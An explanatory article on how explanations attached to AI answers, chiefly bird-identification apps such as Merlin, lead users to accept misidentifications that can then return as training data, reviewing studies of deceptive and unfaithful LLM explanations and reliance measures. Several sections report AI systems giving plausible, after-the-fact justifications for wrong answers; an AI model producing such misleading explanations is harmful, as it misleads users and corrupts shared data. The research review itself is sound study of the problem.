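# How explanations of AI misidentifications create overtrust and mistrust, and how users' data can feed the errors back

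## Bird identification apps, their explanations and the worry users raised

Bird identification apps name a bird from a photograph or a sound recording. Merlin Bird ID, a widely used app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, serves both beginners and professional ornithologists. Such apps sometimes misidentify birds. In *Help Me Help the AI*, for example, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) uploaded a photo of a Marsh Wren to Merlin, and the app returned "House Wren". Both are small brown birds. The Cornell Lab's online guide, All About Birds, describes the Marsh Wren as tiny and rusty-brown, with a short tail that it often holds up, a white eyebrow and black-and-white streaks down its back (*Marsh Wren Similar Species Comparison*). The eyebrow matters most here because the guide uses a more distinct eyebrow to tell similar wrens from the House Wren (*House Wren Similar Species Comparison*).

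Suppose the app had justified its answer with "a small brown wren with a short, raised tail". This description fits the bird in the photo but omits the two marks that would have exposed the mistake. A beginner would probably find it persuasive, and might then accept the name, remember it, and report a House Wren to a database where developers get the photos for the app's next version.

### How an image classifier produces a name

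The software behind these apps is an image classifier. Developers train it on a large set of photos labeled by species, adjusting its internal numbers until the names it produces match the labels. Merlin's photos come from users of eBird, the Cornell Lab's database of bird sightings, who upload them to the Macaulay Library archive. According to eBird, the model runs through thousands of images of each species to find patterns they share.

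A typical classifier gives a new photo a score for every species on its list, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion, the softmax function, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if the scores were 2.0 for House Wren, 1.5 for Marsh Wren and 0 for Sedge Wren, the percentages would be 57, 35 and 8, and the app would display House Wren. These percentages only rank the listed species against one another, so 57 percent does not mean that House Wren would be right 57 times in 100.

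A classifier of this kind also has to choose an answer. When Kim and colleagues uploaded a photo of an airplane, Merlin returned "Ruby-throated Hummingbird". They suggested that the app may have had no "not a bird" option. General-purpose AI models can also be forced to choose. *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, on 10,000 photos of vertebrates from Colombia. The model had to name a species for every photo. It was right for 9.5 percent of all the photos and under 5 percent of those of birds.

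Besides analysing the photo, Merlin asks where and when the user took it and, according to eBird's *Automatic photo ID*, takes into account how often birdwatchers report each species in that area. This helps to exclude a bird that lives on another continent, but is much less useful for distinguishing two wrens that are both common in the same county.

None of these steps produces a reason that a person could read. iNaturalist, a platform where people post photos of wild organisms and help each other name them, wrote in 2024 that its own classifier was good at giving the species but not at explaining why it had suggested that species.

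### The kinds of explanation

Here, an explanation is anything presented with an AI's answer to show why the AI gave it. Researchers in explainable AI have developed several types for images. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models, so they made mock-ups of four of these explanation types.

A heatmap colors the regions of the photo that most influenced the identification. For the mock-up, the researchers trained their own classifier on 200 bird species and used Grad-CAM, a common method, to produce its heatmaps. Many of the Merlin users who saw the heatmaps found them too coarse. "It's just highlighting the bird" was a frequent complaint, and one user asked why the highlighted region was important, which a heatmap cannot show.

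Example-based explanations show training photos that strongly influenced the answer. Beside the misidentified Marsh Wren, the user would see House Wrens that resemble it. People understand this immediately, but the comparison is only as reliable as the user's ability to tell similar birds apart.

A concept-based explanation lists named features with a number for each. In the mock-up for an Evening Grosbeak, a yellow beak counted 1.1 points toward that identification and a long beak counted 1.2 points against it. Users liked that this resembled how birders teach one another, although some did not know what the numbers meant.

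Prototype-based explanations draw boxes around parts of the photo, such as the wing or the beak, and match each to a similar part in a training photo. Fourteen of the 20 users in the study named this kind as a favorite.

The study did not include explanations written by a language model, which are now the easiest kind to produce. The model writes a sentence or two on how to recognize the species. In June 2025 iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm for work in this direction, saying it wanted to offer "a why as well" as a name. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reports that many users objected, some because they expected the tool to spread misinformation about species.

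iNaturalist (2025) released the first result that December, as a demonstration separate from the main site. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to condense comments by 28 prolific identifiers and four staff members into identification tips for about 150 species and other groups. One contributor had already noticed that not all of his comments on the common garter snake applied to the differently colored snakes of the east coast. He had mostly described those in coastal California, where the snake nearly always has a red head. A critic on iNaturalist's forum complained that some summaries were "subtly misleading in ways only an already knowledgeable person can spot".

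### Convincing, faithful and correct

Three properties of an explanation are easy to confuse. The first is whether it is convincing, meaning that it leads the user to accept the AI's answer. This depends as much on the user as on the explanation, because a sentence that satisfies a beginner may seem empty to an ornithologist.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. If a classifier chose House Wren mainly because of a garden fence behind the bird, a heatmap highlighting the fence would be faithful and would give the user a reason to doubt the answer. The sentence about the short, raised tail would be unfaithful, even if it were well written. Text that a language model compiles from naturalists' comments can describe a species accurately, but it cannot be faithful to a separate image classifier, because the language model has no record of what that classifier computed.

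An explanation is correct if it fits the label, meaning the name the AI gave, whether or not that label is right. In the wren case, "a small brown wren with a short, raised tail" fits the House Wren, so it counts as a correct explanation of a wrong answer. A remark about a bold white eyebrow would be an incorrect explanation of "House Wren", but it would serve the user better, since anyone who checked a field guide would see that something was wrong.

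Overtrust means believing an AI more than its reliability warrants, and mistrust means believing it less than it warrants. The matching behaviors are overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice). Behavior doesn't always match belief, since a hurried user may enter a name while doubting it. The acceptance rate is the share of an AI's wrong answers that users accept, so if an app returns 100 wrong names and users accept 60, the rate is 60 percent.

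### What Merlin users hoped for and feared

Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 Merlin users for about an hour each in July and August 2022. They chose people with very different backgrounds. Seven knew little about birds, seven had long experience or worked with birds, and six fell in between. Each participant saw three real Merlin results (a correctly identified Evening Grosbeak, the Marsh Wren and the airplane), each with all four kinds of mock-up explanation. The researchers told participants that the explanations did not show how Merlin really worked.

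The participants were mostly enthusiastic. Fourteen of them hoped to learn birding from the explanations by noting which features the AI relied on and looking for those features themselves. One participant (P1) pointed out that people normally learn this from mentors in the field, and that not everyone has the connections to find one. The participants knew that an AI might rely on different features from an expert's, but this did not trouble them much.

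P20, who had a few years of birding experience and little knowledge of AI, said that a convincing explanation of a misidentification would be "detrimental" to learners, who would believe the wrong name more readily and accumulate wrong knowledge. P19, an experienced birder who also develops AI systems, feared that explanations would encourage users to "double down on the incorrect identification". P19 added that if the AI relied on users to enter or verify data, they could feed the error back into it.

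The same participant described a beneficial version of the loop. If explanations taught people to identify birds better, those people would "contribute solid data, and that data can help inform Merlin", and a better Merlin would teach them better. P19 thought explanations "kind of beneficial" on balance. Both versions follow the same steps but differ in whether explanations improve or worsen users' judgment.

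P19's reaction to the Marsh Wren heatmap suggests that what users take from an explanation depends on what they already know about birds. P19 could tell from the heatmap how the mistake had arisen, because it did not highlight the parts that distinguish one wren from another, such as the white eyebrow. A person would have to know about the eyebrow already to notice this. P19 also said that example photos would not help a non-expert reach a more accurate answer in a difficult case. P6 and P10 doubted that the explanations would reflect how Merlin actually identifies birds if it adopted them. P6 said that example photos felt like "cheating interpretability" unless the AI really worked by grouping similar photos.

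The participants expressed these fears about mock-ups. None of them used an explanation to identify a bird, so the study gives no acceptance rate and cannot show whether anyone would have learned a wrong name or passed one on. The participants were also active users who had volunteered to talk about the app. The interviews do give a specific account, from people who know the app well, of how the harm would come about. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) uses the same interviews to examine users' trust in Merlin more generally. P19's condition about user data has become more pressing because the Cornell Lab planned in 2026 to pass Merlin's identifications to eBird (Pal, 2026, *Merlin bird ID app is now eyeing a global database*; Coleman, 2026, *My favorite bird identification app will soon feed a huge biodiversity database*).

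Kim and colleagues called P19's harmful version a "negative feedback loop", which in everyday speech means a loop with bad results. In engineering, however, negative feedback counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it switches off the heating in a warm room, while positive feedback amplifies a change. If each model's errors made the next model worse, an engineer would call that positive feedback. The term "harmful feedback loop" avoids this confusion and means a cycle in which a model's errors, once users accept them, become training data that preserves or increases those errors.

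### The chain from a wrong answer to the next model

The worry that P19 and P20 described has six links. In the wren case they run as follows:

1. Wrong answer: the app returns "House Wren" for a Marsh Wren.
2. Explanation: the app displays a reason that makes the name look right.
3. Acceptance: the user goes along with the name instead of rejecting it or looking further.
4. Belief: the user now thinks that House Wrens look like this, and carries the idea to the next bird.
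5. Label: the user enters "House Wren" with the photo, or agrees when someone else has done so. The database then holds a user-confirmed label, meaning a name that it stores because one or more users entered it or agreed with it.
6. Retraining: developers train the next model on a set of photos that includes this one under the wrong name.

The chain can break at any link, and evidence for one link is weak evidence for the others. Users' beliefs are partly separate from the data they contribute. A user can record a name without believing it, and a user who has learned the wrong name for a wren can go on using it for years without uploading a photo. The last two links are the most open to outside correction, because other people or other software may catch a wrong label before developers use it. According to eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media*, Merlin's model learned from millions of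 photos that users had contributed, and it now checks users' new photos for possible misidentifications.

The number of misidentifications that reach an app's next training set depends on how many users accept and record, and how many of those records reviewers correct. As a hypothetical example, suppose an app returns 1,000 wrong names, users accept 600 of them and record 300, and reviewers correct 200 of those records. Then 100 errors reach the training set. If a more persuasive explanation led users to accept 900 of the wrong names, and users recorded and reviewers corrected them at the same rates, 150 errors would reach it.

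## Why a convincing explanation makes a wrong answer easier to accept

The increase from 600 to 900 accepted misidentifications was hypothetical. Whether explanations actually raise the acceptance rate depends partly on how the software generates them and partly on how people respond to being given a reason.

### An explanation made to fit the answer

Suppose a language model has called a Marsh Wren a House Wren, and the user asks why. As Sarkar (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, the model runs again. It predicts, word by word, a text that suits the request, without access to the calculations that produced "House Wren". Asking for the name and the reason in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the reason is still predicted text. Sarkar calls such an explanation an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. The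 argument applies less clearly to newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since that reasoning can affect the answer.

A model can write such a text for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and researchers make use of this when they prepare experiments. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, gave news headlines to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and had it complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) chose 12 factual questions. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. They got a readable paragraph every time. (This is the same Kim who led the Merlin interviews.)

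A model could likewise support either name for the wren. For "House Wren", it can mention the short, raised tail, and for "Marsh Wren", it can mention the white eyebrow. The name determines the explanation, so the explanation isn't a second opinion on the name. A friend who looked at the photo without knowing the app's answer and also thought it was a House Wren would be giving a second opinion, because the friend might have disagreed.

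Explanations that use pictures share this weakness to varying degrees. Example photos show whichever species the app has named. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues note in *Explanations considered harmful* that one module typically produces the advice and another the explanation, often with a different technique, so the two may not match. A heatmap calculated from the classifier itself is at least tied to what the classifier did, but it too shows only the parts of the photo that counted toward the name on the screen.

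### How much a convincing explanation should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. For an answer that comes with a convincing explanation, the rule is:

P(right | convincing) = P(right) × P(convincing | right) ÷ [P(right) × P(convincing | right) + P(wrong) × P(convincing | wrong)]

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(convincing | wrong) is the share of the AI's wrong answers that come with a convincing explanation.

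Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 80 percent are right. Convincing explanations accompany 90 percent of the right answers and 80 percent of the wrong ones, so 720 right answers and 160 wrong answers have one. A user who sees a convincing explanation should then be about 82 percent sure that the answer is right (720/880), only two percentage points more than without the explanation.

If convincing explanations accompany only 30 percent of the wrong answers, 720 right answers still have one, but only 60 wrong answers do, so the user can be about 92 percent sure (720/780). A convincing explanation multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the ratio between the two shares. Odds of 4 to 1 become 4.5 to 1 when the ratio is 90 to 80, and 12 to 1 when it is 90 to 30.

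In this example, overtrust means treating the first kind of AI as if it were the second. A user who does this would expect about 68 of the 880 convincingly explained answers to be wrong, but 160 are. The mistake is larger when the AI is less accurate. If the AI is right only half the time, as it might be when distinguishing two very similar wrens, a convincing explanation should leave the user 53 percent sure of the answer with the first kind of AI and 75 percent sure with the second.

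An unconvincing explanation should lower the user's confidence to 67 percent with the first AI and to 36 percent with the second. An AI whose explanations are unconvincing when it is wrong therefore helps users notice its errors.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that language models can be close to the first kind. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Responses with explanations averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. However, the researchers deliberately asked for the wrong explanations and picked questions that most people get wrong, so the explanations that accompany a model's spontaneous errors may be less convincing.

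*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to agreement between an AI's verdicts when that agreement doesn't make its advice more likely to be right. The researchers asked 240 people whether used cars' prices were reasonable or too high, and gave them advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Half the participants saw only the overall advice. The others also saw one verdict based on the photos and another based on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed.

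Agreement between the verdicts was therefore worthless as evidence, yet it persuaded people. On cars where the verdicts agreed, participants who could see the agreement accepted 75 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 62.5 percent among those who saw only the overall advice. The verdicts were not independent, because both came from the same model. The result rests on only eight cars with wrong advice, but it comes close to directly demonstrating the error in the Bayes example.

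### Why people give weight to any reason

When a person gives a detailed reason for calling a bird a wren, the detail is usually a sign of knowledge, because someone who knew nothing about wrens would struggle to invent it. A language model can easily produce a detailed reason for any name, whether or not it is correct. People may still treat the detail as a sign of knowledge because doing so works well enough with other people.

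An explanation can persuade people even when it contains no useful information. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which Langer and colleagues found that people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tried something similar in software with "placebic" explanations, which were worded like justifications but contained no relevant information. According to Cabitza and colleagues, these produced about as much trust as real explanations.

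Comments from participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues fit this account. Twenty-eight of the 308 wrote that they had gone against the AI when it gave no explanation, and one said that an answer without one was "too hard to trust". When the AI was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3 percent of the time if it gave only its answer, but only 27.6 percent of the time if it also gave an explanation. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), who review such experiments in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, suggest that explanations may make an answer "feel complete without making it easier to evaluate". They also point out that nearly all researchers measure whether people follow the advice, but few measure whether people doubted it first. The psychological part of the account therefore has less direct support than the effect on behavior.

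Many people also assume that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the system reached its answer. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine interpreted ChatGPT's text this way, at least to some extent. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected this idea. One said that ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

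### False headlines with reasons attached

Danry and colleagues tried to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the wrong answer. Their 589 participants each saw 20 news headlines and rated how true each seemed, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half saw only the label, while the rest also saw an explanation. Everyone received both right and wrong labels.

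The coefficients in the researchers' statistical model add up to these average ratings:

| Headline and AI's label | Label only | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, labeled false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, labeled true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, labeled true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, labeled false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Without explanations, a wrong label raised belief in a false headline by 0.71 points compared with a right label. Explanations increased that difference by about 45%, to 1.03 points, so the label itself still accounted for most of the effect. Explanations also strengthened the effect of wrong labels on true headlines. People who read them rated false headlines that the AI called true slightly higher than true headlines that it called false, though the average rating for those false headlines stayed below 3, the middle of the scale.

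Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, moving headline ratings by an average of 0.68 points compared with 0.39. The comparison is uneven, though, because someone who already doubts a false headline can lower their rating only a little when the AI correctly calls it false, but can raise it a lot when the AI calls it true.

The content of the explanations also mattered. The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. "This is a House Wren because House Wrens eat insects" would be invalid, because House Wrens do eat insects but that doesn't show that this bird is one. Wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less with invalid explanations than with valid ones. For true headlines, there was no significant difference. At least some participants were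 therefore reading the explanations critically.

Neither self-rated knowledge nor reflective thinking gave participants much protection from misleading explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline moved somewhat further toward believing it when the AI explained its wrong label. A high score on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong labels, but adding explanations did not influence them more than anyone else.

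Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements. A wrong label alone raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and adding an explanation raised it by only another 0.01. Using a bird app may be more like judging trivia than judging political headlines. People often have a view about a political headline before an AI comments on it, but a beginner may have no opinion about what a small brown bird is, and may accept the AI's name for it without needing a reason.

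However, at least one of the trivia statements was mislabeled. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the "deceptive" explanation, which gave that color, was accurate. If other statements were also mislabeled, the trivia result would be hard to interpret.

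### Right and wrong answers to factual questions

Kim and colleagues measured acceptance more directly. Each of their 308 participants answered eight questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half the people in a pilot study had chosen the right one. Participants saw a response from an AI that the researchers called Theta. The researchers did not tell them that Theta was right half the time.

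When the response included no links to sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 percent and with wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 percent. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to guess wrong. An explanation also made people more confident after a wrong answer, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

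Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One supported the answer that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with population figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. Participants still accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves.

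People could notice that 213 million is not two-thirds of 430 million without outside knowledge, but they would need a field guide or some knowledge of wrens to notice that a House Wren doesn't have a bold white eyebrow. An incorrect explanation of a bird identification would therefore probably help fewer users catch the mistake.

### When the user knows something the AI does not

Someone who photographs a wren may also have heard it sing, which a photo classifier cannot take into account. This knowledge should help the person reject a wrong name. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning.

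The study's 752 participants played hiring managers. They saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience and predicted whether the candidate would be hired, first alone and then with a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each correct decision earned them 7.5 cents. After 20 candidates, the researchers added a third rating, for personality fit, which had the most influence on the outcome, and told participants that the AI did not have access to it. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendations, while others also saw a short or long version of its reasoning.

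Once participants had the third rating, they agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3 percent with the short version and 81.7 percent with the long one. Length made no real difference, which suggests that people responded more to the presence of reasoning than to the amount. The third rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group without reasoning, but by 16.2 and 15.0 points in the other two groups.

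Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out what people knew, but their figures are also compatible with a milder reading. They measure improvement from the first 20 candidates to the second 20, and reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate on the first 20, so they had less room to improve. The agreement figures also combine right and wrong advice, so they do not give an acceptance rate. The experiment does show that neither telling people about a gap in the AI's information nor having them decide for themselves first stopped its reasoning from influencing them.

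### Whether more persuasive wording has more effect

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts either whether a student had passed a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was correct about 70 percent of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

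Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase in people following the AI, compared with showing the prediction alone. The researchers had expected more persuasive wording to have a stronger effect, but the increase with mildly persuasive text fell just short of significance, and the effect tapered off with extremely persuasive text. The extremely persuasive text slowed people's decisions, and its exaggerated and manipulative language may have put them off.

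Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. An unplanned follow-up analysis suggests this was because much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions, which offset the benefit of following correct ones. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right.

For a bird app, the effect of neutral wording is the more worrying result. Developers are unlikely to write explanations that plead with users to accept an identification of a House Wren. But a plain description of the bird's size, color and tail is what a field guide would print, and that style increased reliance most.

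### The white-box paradox and the XAI halo effect

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations would help people and AI systems working together outperform either alone. They found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was right, contrary to a common expectation that explanations would expose an AI's mistakes. The models and explanations in the experiment are now old, but later researchers have repeatedly found the same pattern with language models.

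Explainable AI (XAI) usually aims to open the "black box", a model whose workings nobody can see. Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) warned in *Painting the black box white* that explanation methods may only make the model appear transparent. This can lead to the "white-box paradox", in which a plausible explanation convinces the user to accept wrong advice, so a feature meant to expose errors helps to hide them. P20 feared this would happen to learners who see a convincing explanation of a misidentification.

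Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) describe much the same problem in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*. They had 136 people judge an AI's answers to questions about short texts. Those who trusted the AI more, and were more satisfied with its explanations, generally performed worse. The AI was wrong half the time, so a trusting person was bound to do badly, but the result is still a warning to developers who judge explanations by how much users like them.

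Cabitza and colleagues use "XAI halo effect" for the opposite case, in which a bad explanation leads the user to reject correct advice. The name comes from the halo effect in psychology, where an impression of one quality affects the judgment of another. Here, a poor impression of the explanation makes the user judge the answer poorly too. For example, an app might correctly identify a Marsh Wren but justify the answer with a feature the user cannot see in the photo, and the user might then reject the identification.

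To test this, they gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot. When the advice was right, students solved significantly fewer puzzles if the explanation was irrelevant than if it was sound. But their confidence did not fall significantly, so many of them may not have noticed a problem with the explanation. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they distrusted it. The sample was also very small.

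### Why some experiments show harm and others do not

Mishra and colleagues also tested written explanations in their car-price experiment, and the results were better than we would expect from the white-box paradox. Explanations raised the share of right advice people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, but this change was not statistically significant. Overall, people made more correct decisions with explanations.

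This is evidence that explanations can help, but the researchers warn against concluding that people detected errors better. When they compared the effect of explanations on right and wrong advice, they found no significant difference. People may have just followed the AI more often, which helps when it is right 75 percent of the time. There were also three times as many cases of right advice as of wrong advice, so a change in how often people overrode wrong advice was harder to detect. The estimate is compatible with explanations lowering the odds of overriding wrong advice by 31 percent or raising them by 20 percent.

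The contrast with Kim and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. The table gives the results of both experiments without and with explanations, leaving out the responses with sources in Kim's:

| Experiment | AI right | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 50% | 67.2% → 78.2% | 78.2% → 82.8% | 44.5% → 47.7% |
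| Mishra and colleagues | 75% | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 62.4% → 65.4% |

In both, people followed right advice more and wrong advice slightly more, and their share of correct decisions rose by about three percentage points. Whether this counts as harm depends largely on whether one considers only the wrong answers or all the answers.

Whether explanations improve decisions overall depends on how often the AI is right. If an explanation raised agreement with right and wrong advice by the same amount, it would improve decisions in a two-choice task whenever the AI was right more than half the time. With the increases Mishra and colleagues measured, the AI would need to be right only about a third of the time. Both calculations assume that people would react the same way to a less reliable AI. They also assume only two choices, so that rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. With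 more choices, a birder who rejects "House Wren" still has to work out that the bird is a Marsh Wren.

For a database of sightings, the more useful figure is the share of accepted names that are wrong. Suppose a bird app had the same rates as the car-price experiment. Out of 1,000 answers, users would accept about 524 right names and 150 wrong ones without explanations, and about 560 right names and 156 wrong ones with them. The explanations would add about six more wrong names to the database, but about 22 percent of the accepted names would be wrong in both cases.

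The explanations also differed between experiments. Danry and colleagues kept only the best examples of GPT-3's output, to study deceptive explanations at their most effective. Mishra and colleagues used whatever explanations GPT-5.1 gave with its advice. People accept fewer wrong answers when the explanations contain visible contradictions or bad logic, as the results on such explanations show.

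Finally, people differ in how well they can check an explanation against the case. The participants judging car prices had photos and specifications, and had bought or evaluated a used car before. Those judging headlines had little besides the headline and what they already knew. A birder has the photo, but it helps only if the birder knows which marks to look for. Morrison and colleagues examined this difference in knowledge in an experiment on bird identification.

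## Experiments with birds and mushrooms: expertise and the form of the explanation

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) found that knowing the right field marks helps birders reject a wrong name that comes with a convincing explanation, though not reliably. Experts resisted wrong advice better than non-experts, but when the AI supported a wrong name with three photos that matched it, experts gave up most of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

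### Twelve birds, named twice

The researchers recruited 136 people, mainly through birding and conservation groups and a website for hiring study participants. Each took a test on six birds, ranging from the familiar Downy Woodpecker to a female Hooded Warbler, which looks very different from the male. An algorithm sorted the participants by score into 83 experts, who averaged 84 percent, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 percent.

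Participants then identified 12 birds from photos. They named each bird on their own, clicked a button to see the AI's answer and explanation, and named it again. The AI was right about 86 percent of the time on the photos the researchers chose from, but each participant saw six photos the AI had identified correctly and six it had misidentified.

About half the participants saw a one-sentence description with each answer. For a Magnolia Warbler, it mentioned a yellow belly, black stripes on the breast and a grey head. The others saw the three training photos most similar to the new one by the AI's measurements, without species names. The researchers also varied the tone, adding words such as "definitely" to some explanations and "might be" to others, and leaving the rest neutral.

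Half the explanations were correct, meaning, as before, that they fit the AI's label whether or not the label was right. A correct description agreed with the information on All About Birds about the species the AI named. A correct set of examples showed that species in all three photos, while an incorrect set had at least two photos of other species. In one incorrect set, the AI correctly identified a Nashville Warbler, but its examples were a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart.

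Under this definition, an explanation can count as incorrect even when its example photos show the right species. For instance, the AI called one Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three of its example photos showed Tennessee Warblers.

### Measuring who changes their answer

A wrong final answer doesn't show that the AI misled anyone, because the person might have made the same mistake alone. Morrison and colleagues therefore used two measures, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that take the first answer into account:

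- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = initial errors that people corrected after right advice ÷ all initial errors followed by right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right initial answers that people kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right initial answers followed by wrong advice

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Morrison and colleagues added a third measure, "deception of reliance", which is the RAIR or RSR with correct explanations minus the same measure with incorrect ones.

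Suppose a birder correctly names 20 birds and the AI contradicts her every time. For ten of them, the examples match the AI's wrong name, and she keeps her own answer three times. For the other ten, the examples don't match, and she keeps it six times. Her RSR is 0.3 with correct explanations and 0.6 with incorrect ones, so the deception of reliance is −0.3. It is negative because the correct explanations misled her more than the incorrect ones.

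Suppose she also gets 20 birds wrong that the AI gets right. She switches to the right name eight times out of ten when the examples match it and six times out of ten when they don't. Her RAIR is 0.8 with correct explanations and 0.6 with incorrect ones, a difference of +0.2, so here the incorrect explanations misled her more. The researchers combine the two differences as √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36, which gives the size of the overall effect but not its direction.

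Neither RAIR nor RSR covers cases where both the person and the AI are wrong. If a beginner guesses "sparrow" for a Marsh Wren and then accepts "House Wren" from the app, neither measure counts it, although this is what P20 worried about. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of ways to measure reliance, adds that research on how valid such measures are across fields is still limited.

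### Experts and matching photos

When the AI was wrong, experts who saw example photos had an RSR of 0.57 if the photos did not match its label, but only 0.29 if they did. In other words, they abandoned 71 percent of their right answers when all three photos showed the species the AI had wrongly named. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the RSR values and the statistical model both support the direction given here.)

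Morrison and colleagues suggest that experts found consistent examples convincing. One participant wanted the AI to use confident language "when all of the reference pictures match up". In the experiment, however, matching photos accompanied right and wrong answers equally often, so they were not evidence that the AI was right. Participants in the car-price experiment made a similar mistake when they gave weight to agreement between the AI's verdicts. But Mishra and colleagues found that visible disagreement between those verdicts did not change people's decisions, whereas mismatched bird photos did.

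Consistency may not fully explain the difference. When the AI was wrong and its examples did not match its label, the three photos showed a mixture of species in only 40 percent of cases. In the rest, they apparently all showed one species, but not the one the AI had named. Sometimes, as with the Tennessee Warbler, that species was the correct answer, so some experts may have kept their answer because the photos confirmed it. The researchers also had only ten cases for each combination of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect examples, so some of the difference may come from the particular birds.

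When the AI's advice was right, experts corrected their own errors somewhat more often if the examples matched the label. The difference in RAIR was 0.16, which is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10).

### Non-experts and mismatched photos

Non-experts reacted more strongly to mismatched photos when the AI was right. Their RAIR was 0.26 lower than with matching photos, meaning they missed many more chances to correct a mistake. A mixture of species probably made the AI look unsure. Among the mismatched sets in this experiment, however, a mixture was a sign that the AI was right, because 90 percent of the sets with right advice were mixtures, compared with 40 percent of those with wrong advice.

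When the AI's advice was wrong, non-experts' RSR was about the same whether or not the examples matched. This tells us very little, because they rarely had a right answer to abandon. Before seeing any advice, the 25 non-experts who saw photos got only 25 of their 300 answers right, and the AI was wrong on only half of the birds, so their RSR may depend on about a dozen decisions. In most cases where the AI was wrong, they had also started with a wrong answer. Neither measure counts these cases, and the study does not report how often non-experts accepted the AI's wrong name in them.

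The AI's advice still made both groups more accurate:

| Group | Explanation | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Text | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts | Photos | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts | Text | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts | Photos | 8.3% | 43.0% |

The AI alone scored 50 percent, so experts using it did better than either they or the AI did alone. Non-experts would have done slightly better by copying all of the AI's answers. Relying on an AI that is right half the time is sensible for someone who can name only one bird in 12. But it is bad for a database of sightings if that person would otherwise have recorded no name.

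### Why written explanations made less difference

The correctness of a written explanation did not significantly affect experts' RSR (a gap of 0.09) or non-experts' RAIR (a gap of 0.03). In another analysis, correct explanations helped non-experts accept right advice more than they helped experts do so, but this result was only just significant.

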